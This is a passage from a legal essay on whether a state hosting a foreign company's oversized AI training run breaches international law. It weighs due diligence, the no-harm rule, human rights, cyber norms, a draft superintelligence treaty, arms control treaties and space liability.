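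A more ambitious argument would rely on the training agreement, whose parties promised one another to keep their companies under the limit. If B's company exceeds the limit in A, this infringes the other parties' rights against B. One could then argue that A has let a company use its territory for an act contrary to the rights of other states, even though A never joined the agreement. This probably goes too far. Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible only if the same act would have been wrongful for the helper too. It would be odd if A were responsible for failing to stop a foreign company but not for actively helping B break its promise.

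### The no-harm rule as custom

Under the no-harm rule, a complaining state needs only to point to significant cross-border harm, or a risk of it, and does not have to identify a right that was violated. The rule applies even if the activity is lawful where it takes place, so A could not answer that its own legislation permits training runs of any size. Coco and de Souza Dias trace the rule from the Trail Smelter award to the ILC's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm, which require states to take all appropriate measures to prevent such harm or at least minimize the risk. The ICJ has confirmed several times that the rule is custom, at least for the environment, and custom binds A whether or not it has joined any treaty.

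Supporters of this view can draw on the ILC's commentary on the 2001 articles. Under it, "significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious. The articles cover activities that will probably do significant harm and those with a low probability of doing disastrous harm. The care a state owes increases with the size of the possible harm, and the state must keep up with technology and science. Coco and Dias conclude that the mere existence of a risk can trigger the duty, so A could not excuse itself by saying that its officials had never looked into what large models might do.

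People who fear advanced AI think it exactly fits the description of a low probability of disastrous harm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, far more than most factories or dams put at risk. But nobody has a defensible way of estimating that probability for a single training run, and at one in a billion the same calculation gives eight expected deaths.

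Another difficulty for this view is that the 2001 articles apply only to activities with physical consequences across a border. Coco and Dias reply that the ILC chose this limit for practical reasons and that the customary law behind the articles is wider. As evidence they cite cases in which states or judges have recognized non-physical harm, including revenue lost when states drew a boundary, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people. They also quote Robert Quentin-Baxter, the ILC's first rapporteur on the subject, who wrote in 1983 that nobody had meant to reduce it to ecology "or to any other subcategory of activities involving the physical uses of territory".

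That quotation gives limited support, because it can equally mean that the subject was physical uses of territory in general. Ridings gives better support, reporting that Quentin-Baxter first intended to cover every activity on a state's territory that harms another state, and that the Commission then narrowed the work to the physical environment. The narrow text is therefore weak evidence that custom is limited to physical harm. It is also no evidence that custom goes further, because the Commission never did the work that would have established a wider rule.

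The no-harm rule may also apply too late. Coco and Dias write that a state breaches it only after the harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. If they are right, the rule would be almost useless against a danger that people want to prevent because it might leave nobody to claim compensation.

### What the climate opinions add

Two advisory opinions have considerably strengthened the no-harm rule since Coco and Dias wrote. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, answering a group of small island states, advised that greenhouse gases pollute the marine environment and that states must take all necessary measures to control them. In July 2025 the ICJ answered broader questions from the UN General Assembly about states' climate obligations. Neither opinion is binding, but a court hearing a claim against A would almost certainly begin with them.

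The ICJ's account of breach is more useful to supporters than Coco and Dias's. As Ridings reports, the court said that a state commits a wrongful act when it does not exercise due diligence in preventing significant environmental harm. The breach is the lack of care, and the court did not require that the state also refuse to pay. A could therefore be in breach in the second week of the training run, when a warning arrived and nobody investigated it. However, the climate was already changing when the court wrote this, so the judges did not have to decide what follows if a state is careless and no harm ever results.

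Both courts also raised the standard of care. A commentary on a Columbia Law School blog notes that the tribunal said a duty of diligence can be "highly demanding". It reads the opinions as rejecting an older belief that each state may decide for itself how much diligence is enough. The ICJ said that courts should determine objectively what its "stringent" standard requires, so A could not settle the matter by declaring that its ministry had done what it thought appropriate.

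The tribunal also tied diligence to precaution. In its view, a state fails to exercise diligence if it disregards the risks of activities under its control, even where scientific evidence of their probability and severity is insufficient. The ICJ also treated precaution as an element of diligence. This helps with AI, where the evidence is plainly insufficient, but both courts were applying precaution within a duty whose existence nobody seriously doubted.

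The ICJ also said that a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private emissions, so a missing law can itself be a breach. If A never required cloud providers to report large customers, it could not plead that its officials had no legal means of learning about the run, much as Britain could not rely on the weakness of its Foreign Enlistment Act.

The court's statements about treaties are perhaps the most valuable to supporters of this view. It said that relevant international rules and standards help determine what diligence requires. States outside the climate treaties still owe the customary duties, and a non-party that does not cooperate with the treaty members in an equivalent way has the full burden of showing that its policies comply with custom. If a court reasoned the same way about AI, A could still decline to join the training agreement, but it would have to justify allowing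 a run twice the size that the parties considered acceptable. The 10^24 limit would be evidence of what a careful state does, though it would not bind A as a treaty rule.

This is a good answer to the objection that treaties bind only their parties, but it depends on A already owing a customary duty concerning the risks of training. States outside the Paris Agreement owe a customary duty concerning emissions because custom required states to prevent environmental harm long before they negotiated a climate treaty.

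### The right to life and the precautionary principle

An argument from human rights law can avoid the question of harm to other states. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI as a possible cause of human extinction. Their argument has one factual premise and two legal ones.

The view's only factual premise is that the risk is not zero. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They concede that scientists disagree about the probability, and that most experts who warn of the risk do not consider extinction likely.

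The first legal premise is the precautionary principle, which holds that when harm could be grave and the effects of delay irreversible, scientific uncertainty does not justify postponing prevention. Lawyers know the principle mainly from environmental regulation, but Druzin and colleagues regard it as a general principle of international law that now extends to any uncertain threat to humanity's existence. The second premise is the right to life. Human rights law forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and obliges them to protect people's lives, including from private actors. The precautionary principle determines how early that obligation begins. Druzin and colleagues conclude from these premises that states must regulate AI development now, without waiting for scientists to agree.

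This argument has real force against a state that has stayed out of the training agreement. More than 170 states are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, so A has probably already accepted its duty to protect life. The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, said in 2018 that a state may violate the right to life by failing to address a foreseeable threat, even if nobody dies. The argument also avoids much of the difficulty of showing that A owes duties to people abroad. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear a claim by six young people in Portugal against more than thirty other European states over their emissions, because the applicants were outside those states' jurisdiction. An extinction risk threatens A's own inhabitants as much as anyone else, and A undoubtedly owes them protection.

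The argument is weakest where it moves from a risk above zero to a duty to act. The Human Rights Committee referred to "reasonably foreseeable" threats, which is a higher bar. Almost any new technology could conceivably lead to catastrophe, and a principle that obliged states to regulate all of them would not help a government decide which to regulate first. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the precautionary principle's exact content. The ICJ has not let precaution alone decide a case, and in Pulp Mills it did not relieve Argentina of the burden of proof.

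Regulating AI also differs from enforcing a particular limit. Suppose A licenses large runs, requires safety tests and sets its own ceiling at 10^26 FLOP. A has regulated AI, and its officials could examine the company's run and approve it. The right to life might still require more of A, but nothing in the argument supports 10^24 FLOP as the limit. A state that has no rules and ignores every warning is much more vulnerable to a claim that it breached its obligations.

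### Does reasoning about the environment carry over?

Some of the due diligence standard developed in environmental law carries over to AI training. Scaling care to the size of the risk, supervising private operators and assessing a project before approving it are sensible methods for any hazardous activity. The idea of due diligence is not specifically environmental either. Ridings infers from the ICJ's wording in Pulp Mills that diligence extends beyond environmental damage, and notes that courts have applied it to the protection of embassies and to armed groups operating from a state's territory.

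It is harder to show that the duty itself carries over from environmental law to AI training. Decades of declarations, treaties and court pleadings show that states accept an obligation to prevent environmental harm. No comparable record exists for computation, apart from governments' conflicting statements about cyberattacks, which concern operations against a target. The default argument of Coco and de Souza Dias does not fully make up for this missing record, because a general rule covers new technology only if the activity falls within the rule, and it is disputed whether training causes the kind of harm that the rule covers.

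The climate courts also had better scientific evidence than a court hearing an AI case would have, because they could rely on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line. Emissions are cumulative, so every ton adds to a known problem. FLOP counts are a much rougher measure of danger. DeepSeek-R1, which probably took more computing than the run in the example, has been free to download since January 2025, and A could reasonably ask what significant risk a smaller run adds. Supporters might answer that better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing each year, and that a limit has to include a margin of safety. This is a good reason to negotiate a low limit, but a less convincing reason to say that customary law already contains one.

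### The International Law Commission's project

The ILC could eventually settle part of this argument. In 2024 it added due diligence to its long-term program, based on a proposal by Ridings. The proposal lists AI development, outer space and global health as new areas where the concept is relevant, but the reference to AI is only a few words long and does not mention training. In May 2025 the Commission moved the topic to its active program and appointed Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who drafts the reports.

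In a talk that September, Ridings distinguished three conceptions of due diligence: the free-standing duty of the Corfu formula, a standard of conduct attached to another obligation, and specific duties of conduct in particular treaties, which scholars have studied less. A treaty duty would bind A only if A had joined the training agreement or another treaty with suitable wording, so the free-standing duty would best suit supporters of this view.

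Ridings has not chosen among them. Even on the Corfu version, Ridings asks which rights of other states would trigger the duty, a question that is hard to answer for a training run. The description of Ridings's Cambridge lecture raises the broader possibility that the ICJ has opened the door to a general customary duty not to harm other states' "rights and interests". Interests are a much wider category than rights, so under such a duty a state that felt threatened by the run would no longer have to identify a specific right that the run violated.

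Ridings's first report, dated March 4, 2026, reviewed the material since the late nineteenth century and listed questions for the International Law Commission to examine. Members considered the report in plenary, according to the Commission's summary of the year's work, *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)*. The Commission adopted draft texts on several other topics that year but none on due diligence.

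In the July debate, Oyarzábal warned against building a general rule out of environmental law. He understood the appeal of doing so, because environmental cases supply the most detailed practice. But he cautioned that some of their elements may be too closely tied to that field, and that a rule based on them might fit other fields only "through distortion". He wanted the Commission to compare different fields first. As a caution, he mentioned that the International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, had a study group on due diligence that ended because it could not find a workable method for such a comparison.

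Oyarzábal also warned that if the Commission treats due diligence as only the prevention of environmental harm, it will merely repeat its 2001 articles. Several states in the climate proceedings had argued for a broader duty that extends beyond the environment and applies even where the harm is not significant. Such a duty would cover a training run far more easily than the no-harm rule does. Oyarzábal did not endorse it, but said the Commission would have to explain how any such duty fits with the 2001 articles.

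Governments could then respond in the General Assembly's legal committee. The Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026) gives October 26 as the start of its debate on the Commission's work. The Commission meets again in April 2027, and Oyarzábal expects Ridings's second report to move from surveying the material to proposing what the law should be.

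## The view that only a treaty can bind the host state

State A can answer a complaint about the 1,000 rented chips without waiting for the Commission, by saying that it never promised anyone to limit training. Two older judgments support this answer. In the Lotus case of 1927, the ICJ's predecessor held that courts may not presume restrictions on the independence of states. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, decided in 1986, the United States had complained about Nicaragua's military build-up. The ICJ answered that no rule limits a sovereign state's armaments except those the state has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. If international law sets no general limit on armaments, it would be surprising if it set one on the computation used to train AI.

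The words "or otherwise" leave room for customary rules. A therefore holds only if due diligence is just a measure of the care that some other rule requires, and if no customary rule covers training.

### Diligence as part of another rule

Neil McDonald (2019), writing as an assistant legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, argued that international law contains no general principle of due diligence. A particular rule may require a state to find out facts and take care before it acts, but only that rule determines how much care is enough. McDonald also distinguished "acting with due diligence", which may be a legal standard, from "doing due diligence", which is ordinary prudence about any bad outcome, including wasted money and bad publicity.

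The evidence is a series of ICJ cases, including two that the other side relies on. In Pulp Mills, the court began with the river treaty's article on pollution and then asked what care that article required. In a case decided in 2005, the Democratic Republic of the Congo complained that Uganda had breached an "obligation of vigilance" in territory it occupied. Congo supported this general-sounding duty with provisions from seven treaty regimes. The Bosnian Genocide case concerned whether Serbia should have acted to prevent the Srebrenica massacre, and the court found the duty in Article I of the Genocide Convention. It noted that many treaties contain duties of prevention, whose content "varies from one instrument to another", and expressly declined to set a standard for all of them.

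McDonald also worries that governments, which take many precautions without saying whether the law requires them, might take fewer if lawyers treated each one as proof of a legal duty. A government considering a voluntary register of large training runs, for example, could well hesitate if the register might later count as an admission that the law required one.

McDonald worked for a government that rejects a binding duty of diligence in cyberspace, so the argument is partly an insider's defense of that government's flexibility. But the central claim fits what Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021), in *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, calls the "conventional understanding" that due diligence forms part of primary rules.

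Corfu Channel is the difficult case for McDonald. The court based Albania's duty to warn on three principles, and McDonald concludes that the duty of diligence came from those principles. But one of them was that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. If that is itself a primary rule, supporters of a general duty do not need a separate principle of due diligence, and much of McDonald's argument does not apply to their position.

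The remaining disagreement is about the word "rights". McDonald quotes the scholar Sarah Heathcote, who argues that one state owes another diligence only in relation to established rights, such as the right of British ships to pass through the strait. Heathcote contrasts this with a state that fails to prevent its banks from collapsing and so sets off a global financial crisis. The crisis badly harms other countries' interests but does not infringe their legal rights, and only non-binding commitments cover the subject.

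The banking example is probably A's best argument. Banking and AI training are both private activities that a government could regulate and that may have enormous consequences abroad. Other states plainly have an interest in what happens in A's data center, but it is hard to say what gives them a right to control it.

### Cyberspace as the nearest test

The other half of A's case is that no customary rule covers training. Governments have hardly discussed whether a host state has duties over training, so the nearest evidence is their long debate about whether a state must stop hostile cyber operations that pass through computers on its territory. If they had clearly accepted that duty, it would be easier to extend it to training in a data center.

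The UN has debated this argument in groups of government experts and, since 2019, in working groups open to all member states. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) traces how the experts came to treat binding law and voluntary norms as separate subjects. The experts' 2013 report recognized that international law applies to states' use of information and communications technologies, and mentioned some expectations about due diligence. In 2015 the experts wrote that states "should not knowingly allow" anyone to use those technologies to commit internationally wrongful acts from their territory. They listed this among the voluntary norms and used "should" instead of "must".

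The 2021 expert report kept the norm in the voluntary section and explained it in more detail. Under the norm, a state that knows of such an act, or has been notified of it in good faith, should take all appropriate and feasible steps to detect, investigate and deal with it. Jack Kenny (2023), a research fellow at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, emphasizes the passage's placement in that section. All five permanent members of the Security Council took part in the consensus. In the same year, the working group open to all states could not agree on even non-binding wording about diligence and moved the subject to its chair's summary. The successor group, the UN OEWG that finished its work in 2025, reaffirmed the eleven "voluntary, non-binding norms".

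These reports are good evidence that governments have not agreed on a duty, but they do not prove that no duty exists. The 2021 report also contains the sentence "Norms and existing international law sit alongside each other", so a voluntary norm might repeat what the law already requires. Canada has written that the consensus on voluntary norms does not rule out a binding rule.

### How governments divide

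Individual governments have also published their own positions. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia, quotes those issued up to 2024. Sorting them by what each government wrote gives the following count of 25 states:

| Position on due diligence in cyberspace | States |
|---|---|
| Binding duty (16) | Austria, Costa Rica, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Romania, Sweden, Switzerland |
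| Not established as binding (4) | Israel, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States |
| Unclear (5) | Australia, Canada, China, Poland, Singapore |

Some of these placements are debatable. Australia, which CCDCOE lists with the first group, wrote only that a state "should" take reasonable steps. CCDCOE lists Canada with the states that call the norm voluntary, but Canada is still studying whether the duty is binding. China used mandatory language, writing that no state "shall" knowingly allow such use of its territory, but did not identify this rule as existing law.

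The count is also incomplete. The chair of the UN talks counted 32 states and two regional groups with published positions, according to Digital Watch. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025) reports new statements from Thailand and South Korea and an updated one from New Zealand, for which the table uses the 2020 text. The European Union adopted a common declaration on behalf of its members in November 2024, as ComplexDiscovery (2026) notes, and the declaration covers due diligence.

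The African Union's position could change the count most. In January 2024 it declared that every state has an obligation of due diligence in cyberspace. Counting each of its 55 members would raise the group that considers due diligence binding from 16 states to 71. But a collective statement is weaker evidence of what each government believes than that government's own statement, and this one describes due diligence as an obligation that "operates in the context of other primary rules", which is close to McDonald's view.

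Supporters of a general duty see the split as a sign that a rule is forming. Most governments that have taken a clear position accept the duty, and they usually derive it from sovereignty rather than from anything specific to hacking. Norway applies it to any hazardous activity that risks harm across a border, "regardless of the nature of the activity". The United States says it has not found the state practice needed for a general obligation. Yet it also wrote that a state notified of harmful activity "must take reasonable steps" to address it, and the word "must" is hard to explain if the state has no binding duty.

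Kenny reads the same record as a lack of agreement. The 16 states are mostly European and disagree about what the duty requires, including how serious the harm has to be. The states with the most advanced cyber capabilities do not accept the duty. Kenny knows of no government that has acted against a cyber operation because it thought due diligence legally required it to, and suspects that some states' statements are meant more to create a rule than to describe one. Custom requires a general practice, and the 16 are only about 8% of the UN's 193 members.

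Kenny also objects to Coco and de Souza Dias's argument that existing duties cover new technology by default. Kenny argues that this reverses the role of consent, because it would bind states unless they had agreed on an exception. States took years to develop duties of diligence about the environment, and Kenny sees no authority for applying those duties to computers. The objection is persuasive about detailed standards, but less so about the Corfu obligation, which the court did not limit to ships or mines.

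Israel objects more specifically that a state typically controls or oversees a polluting power plant, whereas cyberspace is "mostly private and decentralized". Applied to AI training, this distinction works against A, because a thousand chips in one building, with a construction permit and a large electricity contract, are more like a power plant than a cyberattack routed through a dozen countries. A government that accepts Israel's reasoning about hacking could consistently accept a duty to supervise data centers.

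Gronke and Steinbrecher describe another division in the 2021–2025 talks. Russia, China, Iran, Cuba, Pakistan, Belarus and Syria wanted new binding rules. The EU, Japan, Switzerland, Israel and New Zealand were among those that thought existing law was sufficient. A could cite the demand for new rules as evidence of a gap, but this inference is unsafe because Israel and New Zealand wanted no treaty and did not accept a binding duty either. Brazil and the Philippines thought that discussing existing law could eventually lead to new rules.

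The cyber record leaves open whether a duty exists, and it helps A more on the duty's scope. The Netherlands, Ireland and Romania accept a binding duty, but only where an activity violates or affects another state's right and has serious adverse consequences. A hacker in A who shuts down a hospital in another country meets that test, but a company training a model has no target. Costa Rica goes furthest, applying the no-harm rule to non-physical harm even if no right is violated, but one government's position cannot establish a customary rule.

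Even if most states came to accept a wide duty, A could still escape it as a persistent objector, a state that openly and consistently rejects a custom while it is forming. The United States, which hosts more AI computing than any other country, has already begun to build a record of objecting to a duty of diligence in cyberspace.

### What the draft agreement would require of a party

Joining a treaty would remove most of these difficulties. Under Article II of the draft by Scher and colleagues, unauthorized AI development that breaks the limits is assumed to aim to create superintelligence. A state complaining about the run in A would therefore have to prove only that the run exceeded the limit and that A had not done what the articles require. It would not have to prove that the run was dangerous, hurt anyone or violated a separate right.

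The proposed treaty's requirements vary from clause to clause, and no duty is labelled as one of conduct or result. Individual words should not be given too much weight either, because an earlier version carries the disclaimer that its authors are "not well-versed in international law". That version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

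Article I contains the general promise that each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction, and does not permit activities that materially advance toward it. The duty to prohibit requires a result, because A either has a law against such work or does not. The duty to prevent more likely requires effort, because no government can guarantee that everyone will obey its laws. In the Bosnian Genocide case, the ICJ treated even the duty to prevent genocide as one of conduct rather than result.

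Under Article IV, each party agrees to ban training above 10^24 FLOP, not to conduct it, and to "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct it. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the agreement came into force. If the company in the example were improving such a model instead of making a new one, its 1,000 chips would reach that limit in about three days.

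The duty not to conduct such training is absolute, since a government can control its own laboratories. The duty not to permit it is harder to interpret. A government permits what it authorizes and what it knowingly tolerates, and arguably what it could easily have noticed. But it would be strange to say that A permitted a run that the company had hidden from competent inspectors. The duty not to permit is better read as a duty of effort, although a complaining state could reply that the promise not to conduct such runs is absolute, and that nothing in the sentence signals a lower standard for the promise not to permit them.

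The reporting duty is stricter. A party must report any run above 10^22 FLOP, including runs by private entities, to the agreement's technical body before the run begins. The report must contain all the training code and data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then approve the run in writing. The clause has no effort or knowledge requirement. As the clause is worded, A would be in breach on the first day if the company started without a report, a month before the run passed 10^24 FLOP. As in Pulp Mills, A could not rely on information supplied only by the company, because the duty to report belongs to the state.

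The earlier version required reports only for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so it technically required none for a run large enough to break the ban. The November 2025 text removed the upper limit from the reporting requirement.

Ignorance of a run would probably not excuse A from reporting it in advance. The duty to report in advance doesn't mention knowledge, and the omission looks deliberate because another paragraph of Article IV does make knowledge a condition. Under that paragraph, a party that "discovers" a run above the thresholds, through its own checks or in any other way, must report the run and halt it. Both are obligations of result, and A can easily meet them once it has discovered the run, because it can order the provider to cut off the customer. But because the paragraph depends on the word "discovers", a government could avoid these obligations by never looking.

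Article V partly closes that gap by requiring governments to look for chips. Each party "ensures" that every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s is in a declared and monitored facility. The cluster in the example is more than 60 times that size. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, A would have to locate its clusters, consolidate them and submit a register of the chips' location, type, quantity, serial numbers and network connections. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips.

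For smaller stocks outside the declared facilities, the same article requires only "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters. This contrast suggests that "ensures" means more than effort. But the seabed tribunal read "ensure" as a duty of conduct, and Kenny, who resists a general duty, accepts that treaty clauses with this verb require due diligence. A sensible court would probably require the state to file the register on time, but only to make an effort to find every concealed cluster.

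Even a perfect register would not reveal the run, because it lists chips and not the customers who rent them. The 58 days of training could also begin and end between two updates. To detect such a run, the draft relies on a separate article that requires monitoring of what the chips are doing.

### A customer who never enters the country

The phrase "any entity within its jurisdiction" is hard to apply when the customer is abroad. The company conducting the training has its seat and its engineers in B. The cloud provider is within A's jurisdiction, but it only rents out the equipment and arguably does not "conduct" the training. On a narrow reading, no entity within A's jurisdiction conducted the run, so A would have promised nothing about it.

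This reading is possible but weak. Jurisdiction is a state's legal power over people, property and events, and a state has it over events on its territory even when someone abroad starts them. The calculations happen on chips in A, and A's courts can order a local provider to stop them. Article I refers to "borders and jurisdictions", so it was plainly written with territory in mind. Treaty interpreters must also take into account the agreement's purpose, which would be defeated if any company could escape the host's ban by logging in from abroad.

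National positions on cyberspace support the broader reading. Norway considers it irrelevant whether the person responsible is in the country or makes "remote use" of equipment there. The Netherlands says it could ask another country to shut down servers used in an attack, wherever the attacker is. Both positions concern hostile operations, but their reasoning depends on where the machines are. B also has jurisdiction over its own company, so B and the host state could both owe duties about the same training run.

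### What older treaties say about private conduct

Three arms control treaties deal with the same problem in different words. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 ban whole classes of weapons and require their parties to control private laboratories and factories.

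| Treaty wording | Effort or result | Remote foreign customer |
|---|---|---|
| Test Ban Treaty, Article I: "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" explosions at any place under a party's jurisdiction or control | Result for the party's own tests and for the legal ban; probably effort for preventing tests by others | Covered, because the place of the explosion is what counts |
| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV: "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" development and production within its territory, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere | Mostly effort, although having no legal ban at all would be a breach | Covered if the work takes place on the territory |
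| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article VII: prohibit banned activity by persons on its territory, with criminal penalties, and "not permit" it in any place under its control | Result for the criminal law; effort for "not permit" | Less certain for the customer, but the local provider is covered if it assists |
| Draft agreement, Article IV: "not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limit | Result for the legal ban; probably effort for "not permit" | Probably covered, but open to dispute |

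The test ban is the clearest on location, but it is a poor guide to supervising companies because its negotiators were thinking of governments, and an atmospheric nuclear explosion is very difficult to hide. The biological convention is closer to the problem of AI training, since a small private team can do the prohibited work in an ordinary-looking building. Its phrase "necessary measures" is demanding but vague, so a government can argue for years about which measures were necessary.

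The chemical convention gives a host the most specific instructions. A party must pass criminal laws, extend them to its own nationals abroad, set up a national authority and give other parties legal assistance. The convention also forbids assisting anyone in a banned activity, and Article VII requires parties to apply that prohibition to private persons. If the training agreement copied this, a cloud provider that knowingly rented out chips for a prohibited run would break A's criminal law even though its customer did the training. Legislating can cause delay, however. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997 and passed its implementing act in October 1998, a gap of about 18 months, while the draft agreement allows 120 days for consolidating chips.

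A better clause for the training agreement would focus on place, as the test ban does, and be as detailed as the chemical convention. A party could promise to prohibit any run above the limit on computers in its territory, whoever orders it, and to take all reasonable measures to detect and stop such runs. The clause would then clearly cover runs ordered by remote customers, and a court could tell which part of the promise was about effort.

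### A host outside the agreement

None of this wording binds A if A has not joined the treaty. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft confirms that even the parties would not have to enforce the ban against non-parties. Article I requires them only to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to dissuade and prevent such development in non-party states.

A state can have some duties connected to a treaty without being a party to it. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Inviting foreign companies to train above the limit while ratification was pending might well breach this duty, but failing to inspect a data center probably would not. A state can also accept a particular treaty duty in writing without becoming a party. Scher and colleagues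 suggest something similar for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has said it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits nuclear inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The history of nuclear testing shows how a state that refuses to join a treaty might fare. France never joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. Australia and New Zealand sued it at the ICJ in 1973, arguing among other things that such tests violated general international law. The court never ruled on that argument. French leaders had announced that the atmospheric tests would end, and in 1974 the court held that these statements legally bound France, so there was no dispute left to decide. A could likewise acquire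 a duty without signing anything if its president publicly promised, intending to be bound, that no foreign company would exceed 10^24 FLOP there. But a decade after the test ban treaty was made, and with a very large number of states in it, Australia and New Zealand still could not get a ruling that the ban bound a state outside the treaty.

The draft agreement would put practical pressure on outsiders instead. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. The earlier version spells out the trade rule, a presumption against selling AI chips or the machines that make them to any non-party. This could stop A from building its next data center but would do little about 1,000 chips already in the country. The draft also contemplates forceful measures against non-parties as a last resort, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a state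 that never agreed to it.

The UN Security Council could bind A without A's consent to a new agreement, because UN members have already agreed in the Charter to carry out the council's decisions. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, the council required every state to adopt and enforce laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, whether or not the state had joined the treaties on those weapons. A similar resolution on AI training would give A a written duty, and A could no longer argue that there was no rule for its diligence to serve. However, any of the council's five permanent members could veto such a resolution.

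## Two other views: strict liability for the host, or responsibility for the company's home state

Whether State A's duty comes from custom or from a treaty, a court would normally judge A by how carefully it acted. Two other positions make A's care much less important. Under strict liability, A pays for any damage from the 1,000 rented chips, however careful it was. Under home-state responsibility, the main responsibility lies with State B, where the company has its seat. Governments wrote the strict-liability rule for rockets and satellites, and the best authority for the home-state rule comes from deep-sea mining and fishing. None of these texts mentions computing, so extending either rule to training runs is an analogy, not existing law.

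### Liability without fault: the space model

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty departs from the usual rule that states are not responsible for private conduct. Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, including those of companies, and the appropriate state must authorize a company's activities and supervise them continuously. Article VII makes a state liable for damage caused by a space object if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. *Outer Space Liability for Damages*, an encyclopedia entry, notes that Article VII mentions neither fault nor a wrongful act, and that its relationship to Article VI is unclear.

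The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Liability Convention, defines each of the states listed in Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty as a "launching State". A launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim has to prove the damage and its cause, but not carelessness. The convention requires fault for collisions in space, presumably because everyone operating there, unlike people on the ground, has accepted the risk.

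The state that hosts a launch is as liable as the state that owns the satellite. Under Article V, the state that provides the territory counts as a participant in a joint launch, and the participants are jointly and severally liable, so a victim may claim the whole sum from any one of them. Suppose a rocket takes off from State A with a satellite belonging to State B's government and falls on a town in State C. C can claim full compensation from A, even if A's inspectors did everything right and only B knew about the defect. A can then try to recover the money from B.

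If the customer is a private company, the text clearly covers the host, A, but may not cover the company's home state, B. It refers to a state that "procures" a launch, and it is open to argument whether B does so when one of its companies buys the launch. New Zealand has been in A's position since 2017, when the American company Rocket Lab began launching from the Mahia Peninsula. A New Zealand law passed that year requires a license to launch and allows the government to demand insurance and an indemnity from the operator.

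### Cosmos 954

The best-known claim under the convention concerned Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board. It went into orbit on September 18, 1977, and broke up over Canada on January 24, 1978, scattering debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada's statement of claim appears in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), in the space law collection of JAXA, the Japanese space agency. The statement reports that all but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, some of them lethally.

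The search and cleanup lasted until October and cost C$13.97 million, of which Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70. According to *After the Fall*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, Canada excluded from its claim the personnel and equipment it would have paid for anyway, and asked for no interest. After three negotiating sessions in 1980, the two governments signed a protocol on April 2, 1981. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half the claim and just over a fifth of the total cost, without expressly acknowledging legal liability.

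Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been negligent. It complained that the Soviet government had given no warning and had answered urgent questions late, but only to show that the government had failed to limit the damage. Canada did have to show that its losses met the convention's narrow definition of damage, which covers death, injury, impaired health, and loss of or damage to property. Because it claimed only search and cleanup costs, it argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making land unfit for use.

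Canada also argued that absolute liability had become a general principle of international law for activities with a high degree of risk. If this were right, the principle might cover AI training without a new treaty. But a settlement for half the amount claimed, with no admission of liability, is poor evidence of a general principle. And because the Soviet Union launched and owned the satellite itself, the case did not test whether a host must pay for a foreign customer's accident.

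Later authority also goes against Canada's argument. In its 2011 advisory opinion, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) observed that the International Law Commission's work on damage from lawful activities had not produced a rule making states liable for such damage. The Commission's 2006 principles on the subject recommend that the operator, not the state, be liable without proof of fault.

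### Would strict liability work for a data center?

The best argument for applying the space model to training runs is that strict liability gives A better incentives. Under a due diligence standard, a court has to decide how much inspection was enough while A holds most of the evidence, and A may do better if its officials never learned anything that would count against it. Strict liability removes both problems. A would have to pay even for damage it knew nothing about, so it would have a reason to find out what its data centers were doing and to consider whether it wanted such customers at all. A due diligence rule hardly affects that second decision, because a court asks only whether A supervised the customers properly.

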